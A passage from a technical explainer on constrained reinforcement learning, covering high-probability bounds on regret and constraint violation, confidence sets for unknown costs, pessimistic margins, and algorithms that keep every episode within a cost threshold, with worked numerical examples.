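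The truncation level grows with log(1/δ), and the noise bound multiplies that level by √log(1/δ). Yu and colleagues therefore obtain a factor of log^(3/2)(1/δ) for regret but only log(1/δ) for violation.

### How much does higher confidence cost?

The table compares exponential inequalities with Markov's inequality for the example. The exponential bounds allow a failure probability of δ/2 for the dual variable and δ/2 for the noise. The dual variable's part uses the direct calculation from the previous section. The Markov bounds start from the expected violation of about 167.

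| Failure probability δ | Exponential inequalities | Markov's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 293 | 1,670 |
| 0.01 | 334 | 16,700 |
| 0.001 | 367 | 167,000 |
| 0.000001 | 444 | 167,000,000 |

With the exponential inequalities, reducing the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the bound by only a third.

*Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds* uses both kinds of inequality for a primal-dual method with m random constraints. Ignoring constants, its violation bound is

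√K/(ξδ) + m √(K log(m/δ)).

The second term bounds the difference between the sampled costs and their means with an exponential inequality, and the first bounds the sum of the means. The proof controls only the expected value of that sum, so it uses Markov's inequality, which gives a factor of 1/δ. The 2026 paper describes improving this to log(1/δ) as an open problem, but Yu and colleagues proved a violation bound of order √K log K log(1/δ) in 2017, for random constraints with a strictly safe choice and a closely related algorithm. The question can remain open only for the 2026 paper's simpler update, which uses c_k(x_k) without the linear correction.

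The same paper argues that higher confidence inherently adds more regret when a learner sees only its own loss in each round, as a reinforcement learning agent typically does. For problems without long-term constraints, it proves a lower bound on regret proportional to log(1/δ), whereas the noise term in its bound for learners that see noisy gradients contains only √log(1/δ). This is weak evidence for a difference, because the theorem covers only values of δ between roughly K^(−0.07) and 1/4. That range is empty until K reaches hundreds of millions, and K would have to exceed 10²⁸ for it to include δ = 0.01. Within the range, log(1/δ) is at most about 0.07 log K, so the result mainly shows that regret grows at least like log K.

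### Using the variance, and covering every episode at once

Azuma–Hoeffding uses only the range of the errors. Freedman's inequality also uses their variance. If no error exceeds c, and the variances given the history add up to at most W in every run, then

P(M_K ≥ z) ≤ exp(−z² / (2W + 2cz/3)).

For large K, the bound on the total error is close to √(2W log(1/δ)). In the example, W is 1,600, and the bound falls from Azuma–Hoeffding's 152 to 123. The improvement is larger when costs are rare. If every policy incurs a cost of 1 with probability at most 0.01, W is at most 99 and the bound is about 32, while Azuma–Hoeffding still gives 152.

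The noise bound can also be tighter for long episodes. The total cost of H steps has a range of H, but if the costs of different steps are roughly independent, its variance is at most about H/4. The bound then grows like √(HK) instead of H√K, which makes it about ten times smaller for H = 100.

The inequalities so far concern the total after K episodes, for a K chosen in advance. A user who watches the run and stops when the results look good or bad needs a bound that holds after every episode. The proof of Azuma–Hoeffding already contains one. The process

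exp(rM_k − kr²ℓ²/8)

starts at 1 and is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for whole sequences, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

M_k ≤ log(1/δ)/r + krℓ²/8 for all k at once.

In the example, choosing r to suit K = 10,000 gives the line 76 + 0.0076k, which rises to 152 at the end of the run. The same bound of 152 therefore holds at every earlier episode. The bound on λ also holds at every episode, so with probability at least 0.98 the violation never exceeds 323 during the 10,000 episodes.

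This line becomes a loose bound beyond the planned length. After a million episodes it reaches about 7,660, compared with 1,517 for an r chosen for that length. If the length is unknown, a user can choose a new r each time the run doubles in length and divide δ among these stages. The bound then grows almost like √k, with an extra factor that depends only on log log k.

### Rare, very large costs

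The proof needs the average of e^{rX_k} to be finite and not too large. A bounded cost is sufficient but not necessary. The 2026 paper uses the sub-Gaussian condition

E[e^{rX_k} | history] ≤ e^{r²σ²/2} for every r,

which normally distributed noise also satisfies. The rest of the proof is unchanged, with σ in place of ℓ/2. Heavier tails require other methods, such as estimates that limit the influence of extreme observations.

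This requirement reflects a real limit of sampling, which can miss rare, large costs. Suppose an action costs 20,000 with probability 1/20,000 and otherwise nothing. Its expected cost is 1, twice the threshold of 0.5. An agent that takes it in all 10,000 episodes has a 61% chance of never incurring a cost. In those runs, λ stays at zero while the true violation reaches 5,000. Azuma–Hoeffding still holds, but with ℓ = 20,000 its bound is about 3 million.

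### Constraints that change during the run

The noise argument still works if the distribution of costs changes between episodes, as long as V_c(π_k) means the expected cost in episode k. But other parts of the proof fail. The drift argument needs a policy that stays strictly safe, and the average of λ_k (c_k(π*) − b) is at most zero only if π* is safe in episode k. If π* is safe only on average over the run, its costs may be high when λ_k is high.

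The impossibility theorem of Mannor and colleagues concerns arbitrary changes, and, as Yu and colleagues report, holds even when rewards and costs are linear. The two-action example shows how such a result can arise. Regret is now the loss relative to the best fixed policy whose total cost over the run meets the threshold on average. For the first 5,000 episodes, everything is as before. There are two possible continuations:

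- The risky action's expected cost drops to 0.2. Its excess in the first half and its saving in the second then cancel, so always taking it is permitted and earns 10,000.
- Both actions cost exactly 0.5 from then on, so nothing the agent does can offset earlier violations.

Let q be the share of the first half in which the agent takes the risky action. In the first continuation, its regret is at least 5,000(1 − q). In the second, its violation is 5,000(0.6q − 0.3). The agent must choose q before knowing which continuation follows. At q = 0.8125 both numbers are about 940, and any other q makes one of them larger. Both grow in proportion to K. This calculation uses exact expected costs, so better concentration inequalities cannot remove the tradeoff.

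One way around the impossibility is to use a less demanding benchmark. Yu and colleagues describe a companion result by Neely and Yu, who assume that some choice is safe by a fixed margin in every round. If regret is measured only against choices that are safe in every round, both regret and violation can be of order √K even under arbitrary changes. In the example, this benchmark excludes always taking the risky action, because that is unsafe in the first half.

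Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let the benchmark change over time by comparing the agent in each episode with the best policy that satisfies that episode's constraint. The agent has to keep up with the changes, which is impossible if they are too fast. Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides which of two actions costs 1 and which costs 0. One action always costs 0, but an agent that cannot see the toss has an expected cost of 0.5 whatever it does. If the threshold is 0.4, its violation grows by 0.1 per episode on average.

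Ding and Lavaei therefore assume a variation budget B, which limits the total change in rewards, costs and transition probabilities from one episode to the next, plus the total change in the optimal policy. The agent must be given B or an upper bound on it. It periodically resets its policy to choose all actions with equal probability, and it estimates costs and transitions only from recent episodes, because older data may no longer describe the environment.

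If a strictly safe policy with known slack ξ exists in every episode, the method caps the dual variable at 2H/ξ. For finite numbers of states and actions, regret and signed violation are then both of order

S^(2/3) A^(1/3) H^(5/2) K^(2/3) B^(1/3) / ξ

with probability at least 1 − δ, up to logarithmic factors. If the environment changes abruptly N times and is constant in between, B is at most of order NH. If B grows in proportion to K, so does the bound, as the coin example requires.

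Without a known slack, the agent needs to know a bound on how much the costs and transitions will change within each interval between resets. Ding and Lavaei suggest that demand forecasts could provide this bound in supply chains or energy systems. The method then shrinks the dual variable in every episode instead of capping it, and lowers its cost estimates to allow for the expected change. For fixed B, its parameters can be set to give regret of order K^(2/3) with violation of order K^(5/6), or K^(3/4) for both.

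These rates are worse than √K, and the constants are large. With S = 10, A = 5, H = 10, ξ = 1 and B = 10, the formula for known slack falls below the largest possible total cost only after about 160 million episodes. Ding and Lavaei leave the case of an unknown variation budget to future work.

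## How do confidence sets for unknown costs and transitions enter the bound?

The agent can update λ from sampled costs alone, but it must also find a good policy at the current λ, which requires the expected cost of policies it may never have run. It therefore estimates a model of the environment from past episodes. The errors in these estimates are not martingale differences, because the agent chooses its policy with the same data. Confidence sets avoid this problem because they hold for all states and actions at once, so they cover whichever policy the agent picks.

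### From visit counts to the good event

Let n be the number of earlier episodes in which the agent took action a in state s at step h. The estimated cost ĉ of this combination is the average of the n observed costs, and the estimated probability p̂(s′) of moving to state s′ is the fraction of the n visits that led there.

For n independent costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average misses the true mean by more than r to 2 exp(−2nr²). Setting this equal to δ′ gives the confidence radius

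r = √(log(2/δ′) / (2n)).

Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed n, but here n depends on the data, since an agent may abandon an action after a few costly trials. Liu and colleagues handle this by imagining a list of K costs and next states for each combination, drawn before learning starts. Each visit reveals the next entry on the list, so the average after n visits is the average of the first n entries, no matter when or why the agent made those visits. Applying the inequality separately for each n from 1 to K is therefore enough.

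The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are SAHK combinations of state, action, step and count, so the proof allows each a failure probability of δ/(SAHK). The radius becomes

r = √(log(2SAHK/δ) / (2n)).

The factors S, A and H in the logarithm come from the separate estimates, K comes from the possible counts, and the 2 accounts for errors in either direction. In the two-action example with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 15.2 and the radius after 100 trials is 0.28. For the same case, the constants of Liu and colleagues give a radius of 0.42, and those of Efroni and colleagues give 0.58.

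The radii grow only slightly with the size of the problem. With S = 10, A = 5 and H = 10, the logarithmic term in Liu and colleagues' radii, log(16S²AHK/δ), is 25.1. Ten times as many states would raise it to 29.7 and widen every radius by 9%.

For transitions, the proof needs a limit on the total error over all next states. Suppose ten next states are equally likely and the agent has visited the state-action combination 1,000 times. With the constants of Liu and colleagues, a Hoeffding radius for each next state allows a total error of 1.58, out of a possible 2. Bernstein's inequality reduces the total to 0.79 by also using the variance p(1 − p), which is small when the next state's probability p is small. Qiu and colleagues bound the total directly with an L1 radius, which comes to 0.63. With S equally likely next states and n visits, the Hoeffding total scales as S/√n and the other two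 as √(S/n), apart from a smaller term in Bernstein's inequality.

The good event is that all these sets contain the true costs and transitions in every episode. Efroni and colleagues divide the failure probability δ equally among errors in the costs, errors in the transitions and unusually low visit counts. On the good event, the rest of their proof uses no probability argument. In particular, the regret bound contains no sum of sampling noise multiplied by λ_k, because the update uses an estimated cost that the history already determines.

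### Why underestimate costs when the aim is safety?

Any cost in the confidence set is compatible with the data. Most primal-dual algorithms plan with an optimistic estimate, at or below the low end of the set. This keeps the best safe policy π* feasible during planning, although it can understate the true cost.

The earlier proofs relied on the fact that π* satisfies the constraint, so its Lagrangian value is at least V_r(π*) at any λ_k. Now the agent maximises an estimated Lagrangian. Write Ṽ_r and Ṽ_c for its optimistic estimates of reward and cost. On the good event,

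Ṽ_r(π_k) + λ_k (b − Ṽ_c(π_k)) ≥ Ṽ_r(π*) + λ_k (b − Ṽ_c(π*)) ≥ V_r(π*).

The first inequality holds because π_k is the best response to the estimates, and the second because the estimates make π* look at least as good as it is. If the agent overestimated the cost of π*, the regret bound would include λ_k times the overestimate in every episode. These terms might never shrink, because the agent gathers data only by running its own policies and may never visit the states that π* would reach. With optimistic estimates, errors about π* cannot increase the regret bound, so only errors about π_k remain to be bounded.

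Optimism also lets the agent correct its estimates by exploring. If the agent underestimates an action's cost, it tries the action and learns the real cost, whereas an overestimate can keep it from trying the action, so the error persists. Overestimates can even make every policy look unsafe. Suppose that in the example the averages are exact and the agent adds the radius to them. The cautious action then has an estimated cost above 0.5 until the agent has tried it 85 times. Algorithms that aim for zero violation do raise their cost estimates, but they start from a policy already known to be safe.

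### How understated costs add to the violation

When the update uses C_k = Ṽ_c(π_k), λ rises too slowly. The measurement error that an uncapped method adds to λ_{K+1}/η in its violation bound is then

E_c = Σ (V_c(π_k) − Ṽ_c(π_k)).

With a cap U, the comparison argument gives E_c a larger weight. Let E_r be the total by which the agent overestimates the rewards of its policies. Adding the estimation errors to the earlier derivation gives

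Violation ≤ (R + E_r + U E_c) / (U − λ*).

For U = 2λ*, the right side is 2E_c + (R + E_r)/λ*, so the cost errors have a constant weight and the reward errors are divided by the multiplier λ*. The factor 1 + 1/ρ in the violation bound for OptPrimalDual-CMDP has the same origin.

### Why the errors add up to order √K

The first step is to express the error in a policy's cost through errors at single steps. The value difference lemma does this by replacing the estimated model with the true one, a step at a time:

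V_c(π_k) − Ṽ_c(π_k) = E[ Σ_h ( c − c̃ + Σ_{s′} (p(s′) − p̃(s′)) Ṽ_{h+1}(s′) ) ].

Here c̃ and p̃ are the cost and transition probabilities that the agent uses in planning, and Ṽ_{h+1}(s′) is its estimated cost for the rest of the episode from state s′. An error in the transition probabilities matters up to H times as much as an equal error in the cost, because it affects the estimated cost of every later step.

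The expectation is over running π_k in the true environment, so errors count only where the agent goes, and each visit adds data there. Errors in parts of the model that π_k never reaches don't affect the sum, however large they are.

Each error is of order 1/√n, so it remains to add up 1/√n over all visits. A combination that the agent visits m times contributes about

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√m ≤ 2√m.

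At a given step h, the agent makes K visits spread over SA state-action pairs. The sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, with K/(SA) for each pair. This gives 2√(SAK) per step and 2H√(SAK) over all H steps. The agent can therefore know little about many pairs for a while, but it cannot keep visiting pairs it knows little about.

One gap remains, because the value difference lemma weights errors by the probability of a visit while the counts record actual visits. The differences between the two are martingale differences. Liu and colleagues bound them with an inequality that uses their variance, and prove that the expected sum of 1/√n is at most

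2H√(SAK) + 6HSA + 2HSA log K + 5 log(2HK/δ)

with high probability. For S = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and K = 10,000, the first term is about 14,100 and the total about 26,400. Efroni and colleagues instead include in their good event that no count falls much below half its expected value. The lemma that uses this condition prints its inequality the wrong way round.

Multiplying the sum by the size of the errors gives the rates in the theorems. The cost errors contribute H√(SAK), up to logarithms. The transition errors are larger by a factor of H, from the value difference lemma, and a factor of √N, from Bernstein's inequality, where N is the largest number of states that can follow any one state-action pair. The total is of order H²√(SNAK).

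Since N is at most S, this is at most H²√(S²AK), or about 224,000 in the problem above. Liu and colleagues list the bound as H²√(S³AK), which gave the earlier figure of 707,000, because they take N to be as large as S²A. The proof needs only the number of next states for one pair, so the smaller figure is correct, and it matches that of Qiu and colleagues for the same problem. The S³ does apply to Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, which uses a Hoeffding radius for each next state. With constants and the logarithm included, their bound on E_c is 8H²√(S³AK log(16S²AHK/δ)) plus lower-order terms. This bound falls below the largest possible total cost only after more than a billion episodes.

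### The example with learned costs

In the example there are no transitions to learn, and the error is easy to add up. The average can lie one radius below the true cost, and the agent subtracts another radius, so each error is at most 2r. If the agent uses each action 5,000 times, the total is at most

2 actions × 2 × √(15.2/2) × 2√5,000 ≈ 1,560.

With a single action in all 10,000 episodes, the total would be about 1,100. Both figures are worst cases for runs in which the good event holds. If the averages are exact, only the subtracted radius remains, so both totals are halved.

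We can apply this milder assumption to the example, with known rewards, η = 0.01 and cost estimates truncated at zero. For about the first 85 episodes, the optimistic cost of the risky action is below 0.5, so λ stays at zero even though every episode is unsafe. The agent first switches to the cautious action after about 950 episodes, compared with 556 when it knows the costs, and the violation accumulated before the switch is 285 instead of 167.

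Violation then keeps growing because the agent balances the two actions so that their *optimistic* costs average 0.5. Since both estimates are too low, it takes the risky action too often. After 10,000 episodes, it has taken the risky action about 6,450 times, and the signed violation is about 870, of which λ/η accounts for only about 163.

If the agent still chooses actions using optimistic estimates but updates λ with the sampled cost, the violation averages only about 166, almost the same as when the agent knows the costs. The worst-case bound on the measurement error is also smaller with sampled costs. Azuma–Hoeffding gives 152, compared with 1,560 for optimistic estimates.

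This advantage is harder to prove in general. When λ follows sampled costs and the policy follows estimated ones, the terms with λ_k in the comparison argument no longer cancel. They leave

Σ λ_k (C_k − Ṽ_c(π_k)),

which is at most U E_c plus sampling noise. For a capped method, the resulting violation bound is therefore no better than before.

A drift argument for an uncapped λ can improve the rate at which violation grows in the long run. Once λ exceeds 2H/ξ, it falls on average unless the estimate understates the cost of π_k by more than ξ/2. Liu and colleagues prove their counting bound for any subset of episodes determined by the history. If the errors in M such episodes total at most c√M, then at most 16c²/ξ² episodes can have an error above ξ/4. Apart from logarithms, the model errors then add only a fixed amount to λ/η, however long the run is. But c is of order H²√(S³A) with the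 radii of Liu and colleagues. For the modest problem with ξ = 1, there could be 800 million episodes with errors that large, even without logarithms, so the argument guarantees little for runs of realistic length.

### Bonuses and truncated values

There are two ways to plan optimistically when the transition probabilities are uncertain. One, used in the dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, is to search the confidence set and choose the transition probabilities that look best at the current λ. This gives tight estimates, but the algorithm must optimise over models as well as policies in every episode.

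OptPrimalDual-CMDP plans with the estimated transition probabilities p̂ alone and allows for their errors by lowering the cost of every state-action pair. The amount it subtracts is the exploration bonus:

bonus = (cost radius) + H × (sum of the transition radii over next states).

The second part is large enough because no future cost exceeds H, so an error in the transition probabilities changes the expected future cost by at most H times the total error.

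The bonuses add up over an episode, however, and can make the estimated total cost strongly negative. Efroni and colleagues give a range down to −√S·H², while a true cost is never below zero. Their primal-dual algorithm therefore truncates the estimate at every step:

Q_c = max(0, ĉ − bonus + Σ_{s′} p̂(s′) Ṽ_{h+1}(s′)).

True costs are not negative, so raising a negative estimate to zero leaves it optimistic. Doing so also keeps all future values between 0 and H, which the bonus formula assumes.

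Truncation is easy for a method that works backwards from the last step, but Efroni and colleagues could not find a way to include it in a linear program, which chooses visit frequencies for all steps together. As a result, the term that does not depend on K is much larger in the bound for their linear-programming algorithm with bonuses than in the bound for the version that searches the confidence set. For S = N = 10, A = 5 and H = 10, the formula for this term gives 550 million with bonuses and about 66,000 with the search.

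Large constants in the bonuses can also keep the primal-dual algorithm from changing its policy. With the radii of Efroni and colleagues, S = 10, A = 5, H = 10, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bonus after n visits is at least 10,180/n. Since n stays below 10,000 throughout the run, the bonus always exceeds 1, the largest possible cost of a step. The truncated cost estimates are therefore zero for every policy in every episode, so λ never rises. The same bonuses give every action the highest possible reward estimate, so the agent keeps its initial policy for the whole run.

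This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound at that length is larger than the largest possible violation. If ten next states are equally likely, the bonus drops below 1 only after more than 100,000 visits to the same state-action pair at the same step. Shrinking the bonuses could make the algorithm learn sooner, but the proof would no longer apply.

### Why Qiu and colleagues refresh their set only when counts double

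Efroni et al. and Liu et al. update their estimates after every episode. Qiu et al. use a confidence set only for the transitions and update it less often, because their violation bound includes the total change in the agent's plan.

Each refresh of the confidence set can change the plan's visit frequencies by up to 2H in total. If the set were refreshed after every episode, the bound on this change over K episodes would be 2HK, twice the largest possible cost.

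They therefore wait until the visits to some state-action pair have doubled. Here S counts the states of all steps together. A pair that the agent visits m times can trigger one refresh at its first visit and at most log₂ m more. With HK visits in total, there are at most

SA (1 + log₂(HK/(SA)))

refreshes. For S = 100, A = 5 and H = 10, this is about 4,300 in 10,000 episodes and 7,600 in a million. Qiu and colleagues state a weaker count, of order √(SAK) log K, which is enough for their rate but gives about 11,300 refreshes in the shorter run, more than one per episode.

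The delay reduces accuracy only slightly. Between refreshes, the count in use is at least about half the current one, so the radius is at most about √2 times as wide as it would be with the current count. The rule as printed needs a small correction. It requires the new count to be at least the old one, which is also true of a pair with no visits, so the rule would refresh the set after every episode as long as any pair remained unvisited.

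### When the threshold is unknown too

So far, the threshold b has been a number the user supplies. In some applications it is uncertain; for example, the safe load of a power line depends on the weather. SPOT, a 2025 algorithm, handles this case by estimating the threshold as well.

Suppose that the agent estimates the threshold b from one noisy observation per episode, which lies between 0 and 1 and has mean b. After k episodes, the average b̂ has a confidence radius of √(log(2K/δ)/(2k)). An optimistic agent uses b̂ plus this radius as its threshold, which keeps π* feasible on the good event. The looser threshold is a second reason that λ rises too slowly, and it adds the sum of the threshold errors to the violation bound.

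For K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that sum is at most about 1,080, or half that if the averages are exact. Like the error from unknown costs, it is of order √K, but it does not depend on the number of states or actions. Learning the threshold requires no exploration because the agent gets information about it in every episode, whatever policy it runs.

Subtracting the radius from b̂ has the opposite effect, reducing both violation and reward. In the example, if the averages are exact, the lowered threshold stays below the cautious action's cost of 0.2 for the first 80 episodes. During those episodes, no policy appears to satisfy the constraint, so λ rises even if the agent is as cautious as possible.

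The agent can also use the observed threshold directly in the update, just as it can use a sampled cost. The errors are then martingale differences, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds their sum by 152 with probability at least 0.99.

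## How can total violation be held to a constant or to zero?

Two terms make the bound on signed violation grow like √K. One is E_c, the total by which the agent underestimates the costs of its policies. The other is the final length of the virtual queue, Q = λ/η. An agent can offset both by aiming below the threshold. In episode k it replaces b with b − ε_k, where ε_k is the pessimistic margin, and updates the queue by

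Q_{k+1} = max(0, Q_k + C_k + ε_k − b).

The same summation as before now gives

Σ (V_c(π_k) − b) ≤ E_c + Q_{K+1} − Σ ε_k.

Margins of order 1/√k add up to order √K, so with a large enough constant they cancel the other two terms.

In the two-action example, suppose the agent knows the expected costs and plays the best response with η = 0.01. Without a margin, the signed violation is 167 after 10,000 episodes. With a margin of 0.84/√k, the queue still ends at about 167, but the margins also add up to 167, so the violation is about zero. The violation first rises to about 133 over 442 episodes, while λ climbs to 5/3, and then falls because the agent takes the cautious action slightly more than half the time. The margin also removes the 278 units of extra reward that came from violating the constraint, so regret is about zero, but half of the episodes are still unsafe.

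### Optimistic costs with a pessimistic threshold

Liu and colleagues built an algorithm called OptPess-PrimalDual on this idea, for an agent that also has to learn the costs and transition probabilities. In each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It shifts the estimated reward of each state-action pair up, and the estimated cost down, by (1 + HS)√(log(K/δ′)/n) after n visits, where δ′ = δ/(16S²AH).
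2. It finds the best policy for the objective reward − λ_k · cost, with the price λ_k = Q_k/(ξH√k).
3. It updates the queue with the margin and the estimated cost of that policy, truncated at zero.
4. It runs the policy.

The optimistic costs keep the agent exploring. The margin makes the Lagrange multiplier rise faster, but because it is the same for every policy, it never makes an untried action look worse than a familiar one.

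The margin is

ε_k = 5H²√(S³A) · (log(k/δ′) + 1) / √(k log(k/δ′)).

This is the derivative of 10H²√(S³A k log(k/δ′)) with respect to k, which makes the sum of the margins easy to calculate. On the good event, the main parts of the violation bound are:

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Estimation error E_c | +8H²√(S³AK log(K/δ′)) |
| Queue Q_{K+1} | +8H²√K |
| Sum of the margins | −10H²√(S³AK log(K/δ′)) |

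The margins exceed the estimation error by 2H²√(S³AK log(K/δ′)). With at least two states and two actions, this excess covers the queue's 8H²√K. The remainder grows with K, so it eventually covers the smaller terms that grow with log K too.

### Why the margin must first shrink below the slack

The bound on the queue uses the drift lemma, which needs a policy that is strictly safe for the *tightened* threshold. A policy with slack ξ under the original threshold has slack ξ − ε_k under the tightened one. As long as ε_k exceeds the largest slack of any policy, no policy meets the tightened threshold, and the queue can keep rising whatever policy the agent follows.

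Liu and colleagues therefore apply the lemma only from the episode k₀ at which the margin has fallen to ξ/2. For all earlier episodes, the proof allows the maximum violation, H − b. The resulting bound is of order

(H − b)k₀ + H²√(S³A k₀ log(k₀/δ′)).

The bound on total violation does not depend on K, so the total counts as constant. But k₀ is of order H⁴S³A/ξ², up to a logarithmic factor, and the constants are large. The table uses the margin formula with δ = 0.01.

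| Problem | First margin ε_1 | Episodes until ε_k ≤ ξ | Episodes until ε_k ≤ ξ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 5, A = 2, H = 5, ξ = 1 | 7,650 | 130 million | 550 million |
| The same with ξ = 0.1 | 7,650 | 15 billion | 62 billion |
| S = 10, A = 5, H = 10, ξ = 1 | 150,000 | 53 billion | 220 billion |

In the smallest of these problems, an agent that runs one episode per second would need 17 years to reach k₀. If the threshold is b = 2.5, no episode can violate the constraint by more than 2.5. Leaving out lower-order terms, the first part of the constant is about 1.4 billion and the second about 0.4 billion. Their sum, 1.8 billion, exceeds the largest possible total violation until about 700 million episodes have passed, so the constant is far above any violation a realistic run could reach. The same calculation for the algorithm without a margin gives a √K bound, which is smaller than the constant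 for the first six billion episodes.

The large margins would also make the algorithm behave badly in a short run. Over 10,000 episodes of the smallest problem, the margin never falls below 97, so the tightened threshold stays negative. The queue reaches about 1.8 million and the multiplier about 3,600, although the correct multiplier is at most H/ξ = 5. With a multiplier this large, reward hardly affects the agent's choices.

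The agent lowers every cost estimate by at least 1.2, more than the largest cost of a step, and lowers the estimates of rarely tried actions further. It therefore tends to pick the action it has tried least rather than act cautiously. For example, if it visits a state 2,000 times at the same step, and the two actions there differ only in their costs of 1 and 0, it takes the costly action about 750 times.

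Much of this comes from the proof rather than the idea of a margin. The margin must cover the proven bound on E_c, which may be far larger than the actual error. Since k₀ grows with the square of the margin, a margin ten times smaller would shrink to half the slack about 100 times sooner. In the two-action example with known costs, 0.84/√k is at most half the slack from episode 32 onward.

### Starting from a known safe policy

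OptPess-PrimalDual runs policies before it can determine whether they are safe. Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts from a strictly safe policy π̄, which the user supplies along with the policy's expected cost or an upper bound on that cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode of OptPess-LP violates the constraint.

OptPess-LP makes its cost estimates pessimistic by adding the confidence bonus instead of subtracting it. On the good event, a policy's true cost is never above this estimate. At first, the estimated cost of even π̄, which is known to be safe, is above the threshold b, so the agent runs only π̄. Once the estimated cost of π̄ is more than ξ/2 below b, the agent solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose estimated cost is at most b, and runs that policy.

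The algorithm may not yet permit the best safe policy π*, because the estimated cost of π* may still be too high. It does permit a mixture of π* and π̄, but this mixture earns less reward than π*. The algorithm compensates with a much larger bonus for rewards than for costs. For S = 5, H = 5 and ξ = 1, the reward bonus is 546 confidence radii and the cost bonus is 26. The proof needs this extra optimism to ensure that the chosen policy looks at least as good as π*.

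The agent can be limited to running π̄ for a long time. In a run of 10 million episodes on the smallest problem from the table, it needs about two million episodes before it is allowed to try anything else, even if π̄ always passes through the same five state-action pairs and all averages are exact.

### Why the agent has to know the policy

Knowing that a strictly safe policy exists, and even how much slack it has, is not enough to keep every episode safe. Suppose one of two actions has an expected cost of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and the agent does not know which action is which. The slack is 0.2 either way. To be safe in the first episode, the agent must take the higher-cost action with probability at most 1/3. No policy satisfies this for both possible labellings, so in at least one of them the first episode is unsafe with probability at least 1/2. *Learning Adversarial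 MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that safety in every episode and regret growing more slowly than K are incompatible without further assumptions, even for problems with a single state.

In many applications the user can supply a safe policy, such as doing nothing. Stradi and colleagues use it differently from OptPess-LP. Their algorithm, S-OPS, first picks a promising policy under optimistic cost estimates and calculates a pessimistic bound w on its cost. If w exceeds b, the agent tosses a biased coin before the episode and runs the promising policy with probability

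ξ / (ξ + w − b),

and otherwise π̄. The expected cost is then at most b. In the two-action example, no policy can cost more than 1, so an agent that has never tried the risky action can already take it with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. It doesn't need an initial period of purely cautious play.

This guarantee counts the coin toss as part of the policy, so after an unlucky toss the agent may run an unsafe policy for the whole episode.

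If the supplied policy has little slack, the agent can explore only rarely. With a slack of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the probability of exploring in the example drops from 0.375 to about 0.02. The MA-OPS algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) avoids much of this loss by first looking for a policy with more slack, using the supplied one to stay safe during the search. If d is the slack of the supplied policy and ξ is the largest slack of any policy, the search takes 1/(dξ) episodes, up to logarithms and factors of S, A and H. It finds a policy with slack at least ξ/2, which then replaces the supplied policy π̄ in S-OPS. For d = 0.01, ξ = 0.3 and K = 10,000, the regret formula gives about 670, compared with 10,000 for S-OPS with the original policy.

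If the user has no safe policy, a constant number of unsafe episodes can be enough to find one. CV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, uses two learners that play against each other: one chooses policies to reduce violation, and the other picks the constraint that these policies violate most. Once their results show that the resulting policy has enough slack, the algorithm switches to S-OPS. This bounds even the strong violation by a constant, but the constant grows like 1/ξ⁴, where ξ is the slack. This factor is about 120 for a slack of 0.3 and 10,000 for a slack of 0.1, before factors of S, A and H.

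The table lists what each algorithm must be given besides b, K and δ, and how its guarantees depend on K and the slack. The entries hold for slacks of at most 1 and omit logarithms and other factors. For OptPess-LP and S-OPS, d is again the slack of the supplied policy.

| Algorithm | Must be told | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the slack ξ of some policy | constant, signed | √K/ξ + 1/ξ² |
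| OptPess-LP | a strictly safe policy and its slack | zero in every episode | √K/d + 1/d² |
| S-OPS | a strictly safe policy and its slack | zero in every episode | √K/d |
| MA-OPS | a strictly safe policy and its slack | zero in every episode | √K/ξ + 1/(dξ) |
| CV-OPS | nothing further | constant, strong | √K/ξ² + 1/ξ⁴ |

The entry for S-OPS is the improved bound that Zuo and Stradi proved, which depends on 1/d where the original had 1/d². The original analysis bounded how often the agent runs π̄, but it didn't use the fact that when the agent seldom runs a promising policy, uncertainty about that policy also has less weight in the regret. Of the five algorithms, only OptPess-PrimalDual controls violation with a dual variable, which lets it plan with little computation. However, a dual variable that rises in response to measured violation can't prevent violation in the first episode, so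 the algorithms with zero violation have to check a policy's cost before they run it.

### Why low violation costs reward

All the regret bounds in the table contain a factor of 1/ξ or 1/d. For OptPess-PrimalDual, this factor comes from the margin ε_k. If the agent runs π* with probability 1 − ε_k/ξ and a policy with slack ξ otherwise, the expected cost is at most b − ε_k. This mixture loses at most Hε_k/ξ in reward compared with π*, so the best policy for the tightened threshold loses no more than that. Summed over episodes, the loss is of order H³√(S³AK)/ξ, up to logarithms, which is the main term in the regret bound.

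Some dependence on the slack is unavoidable if violation must grow more slowly than √K. Stradi and colleagues proved that any algorithm meeting this requirement must, in some problems, have regret of at least order √K/ξ. Roughly, this is because K episodes of noisy data are not enough to distinguish expected costs that differ by much less than 1/√K. An agent that must not violate the constraint therefore has to allow for the higher cost. Staying 1/√K further below the threshold can reduce reward by about 1/(ξ√K) per episode, or √K/ξ in total. An agent that is allowed violation of order √K can assume the lower cost, so √K bounds are possible without any slack.

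Zuo and Stradi proved a lower bound on regret for algorithms that start from a policy with slack d and may never violate the constraint. The bound matches the regret of MA-OPS in K, d and ξ, up to logarithmic factors. Such algorithms therefore cannot avoid extra regret when the starting policy has little slack, but the extra term, 1/(dξ), does not grow with K.

### How many episodes does a safe final policy take?

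A user who trains in a simulator may care only about the policy that comes out at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, count the episodes needed to find a policy that earns within ε of the best safe reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to constants and logarithms, the numbers are

- SAH³/ε² under relaxed feasibility, where the policy may exceed the threshold by ε
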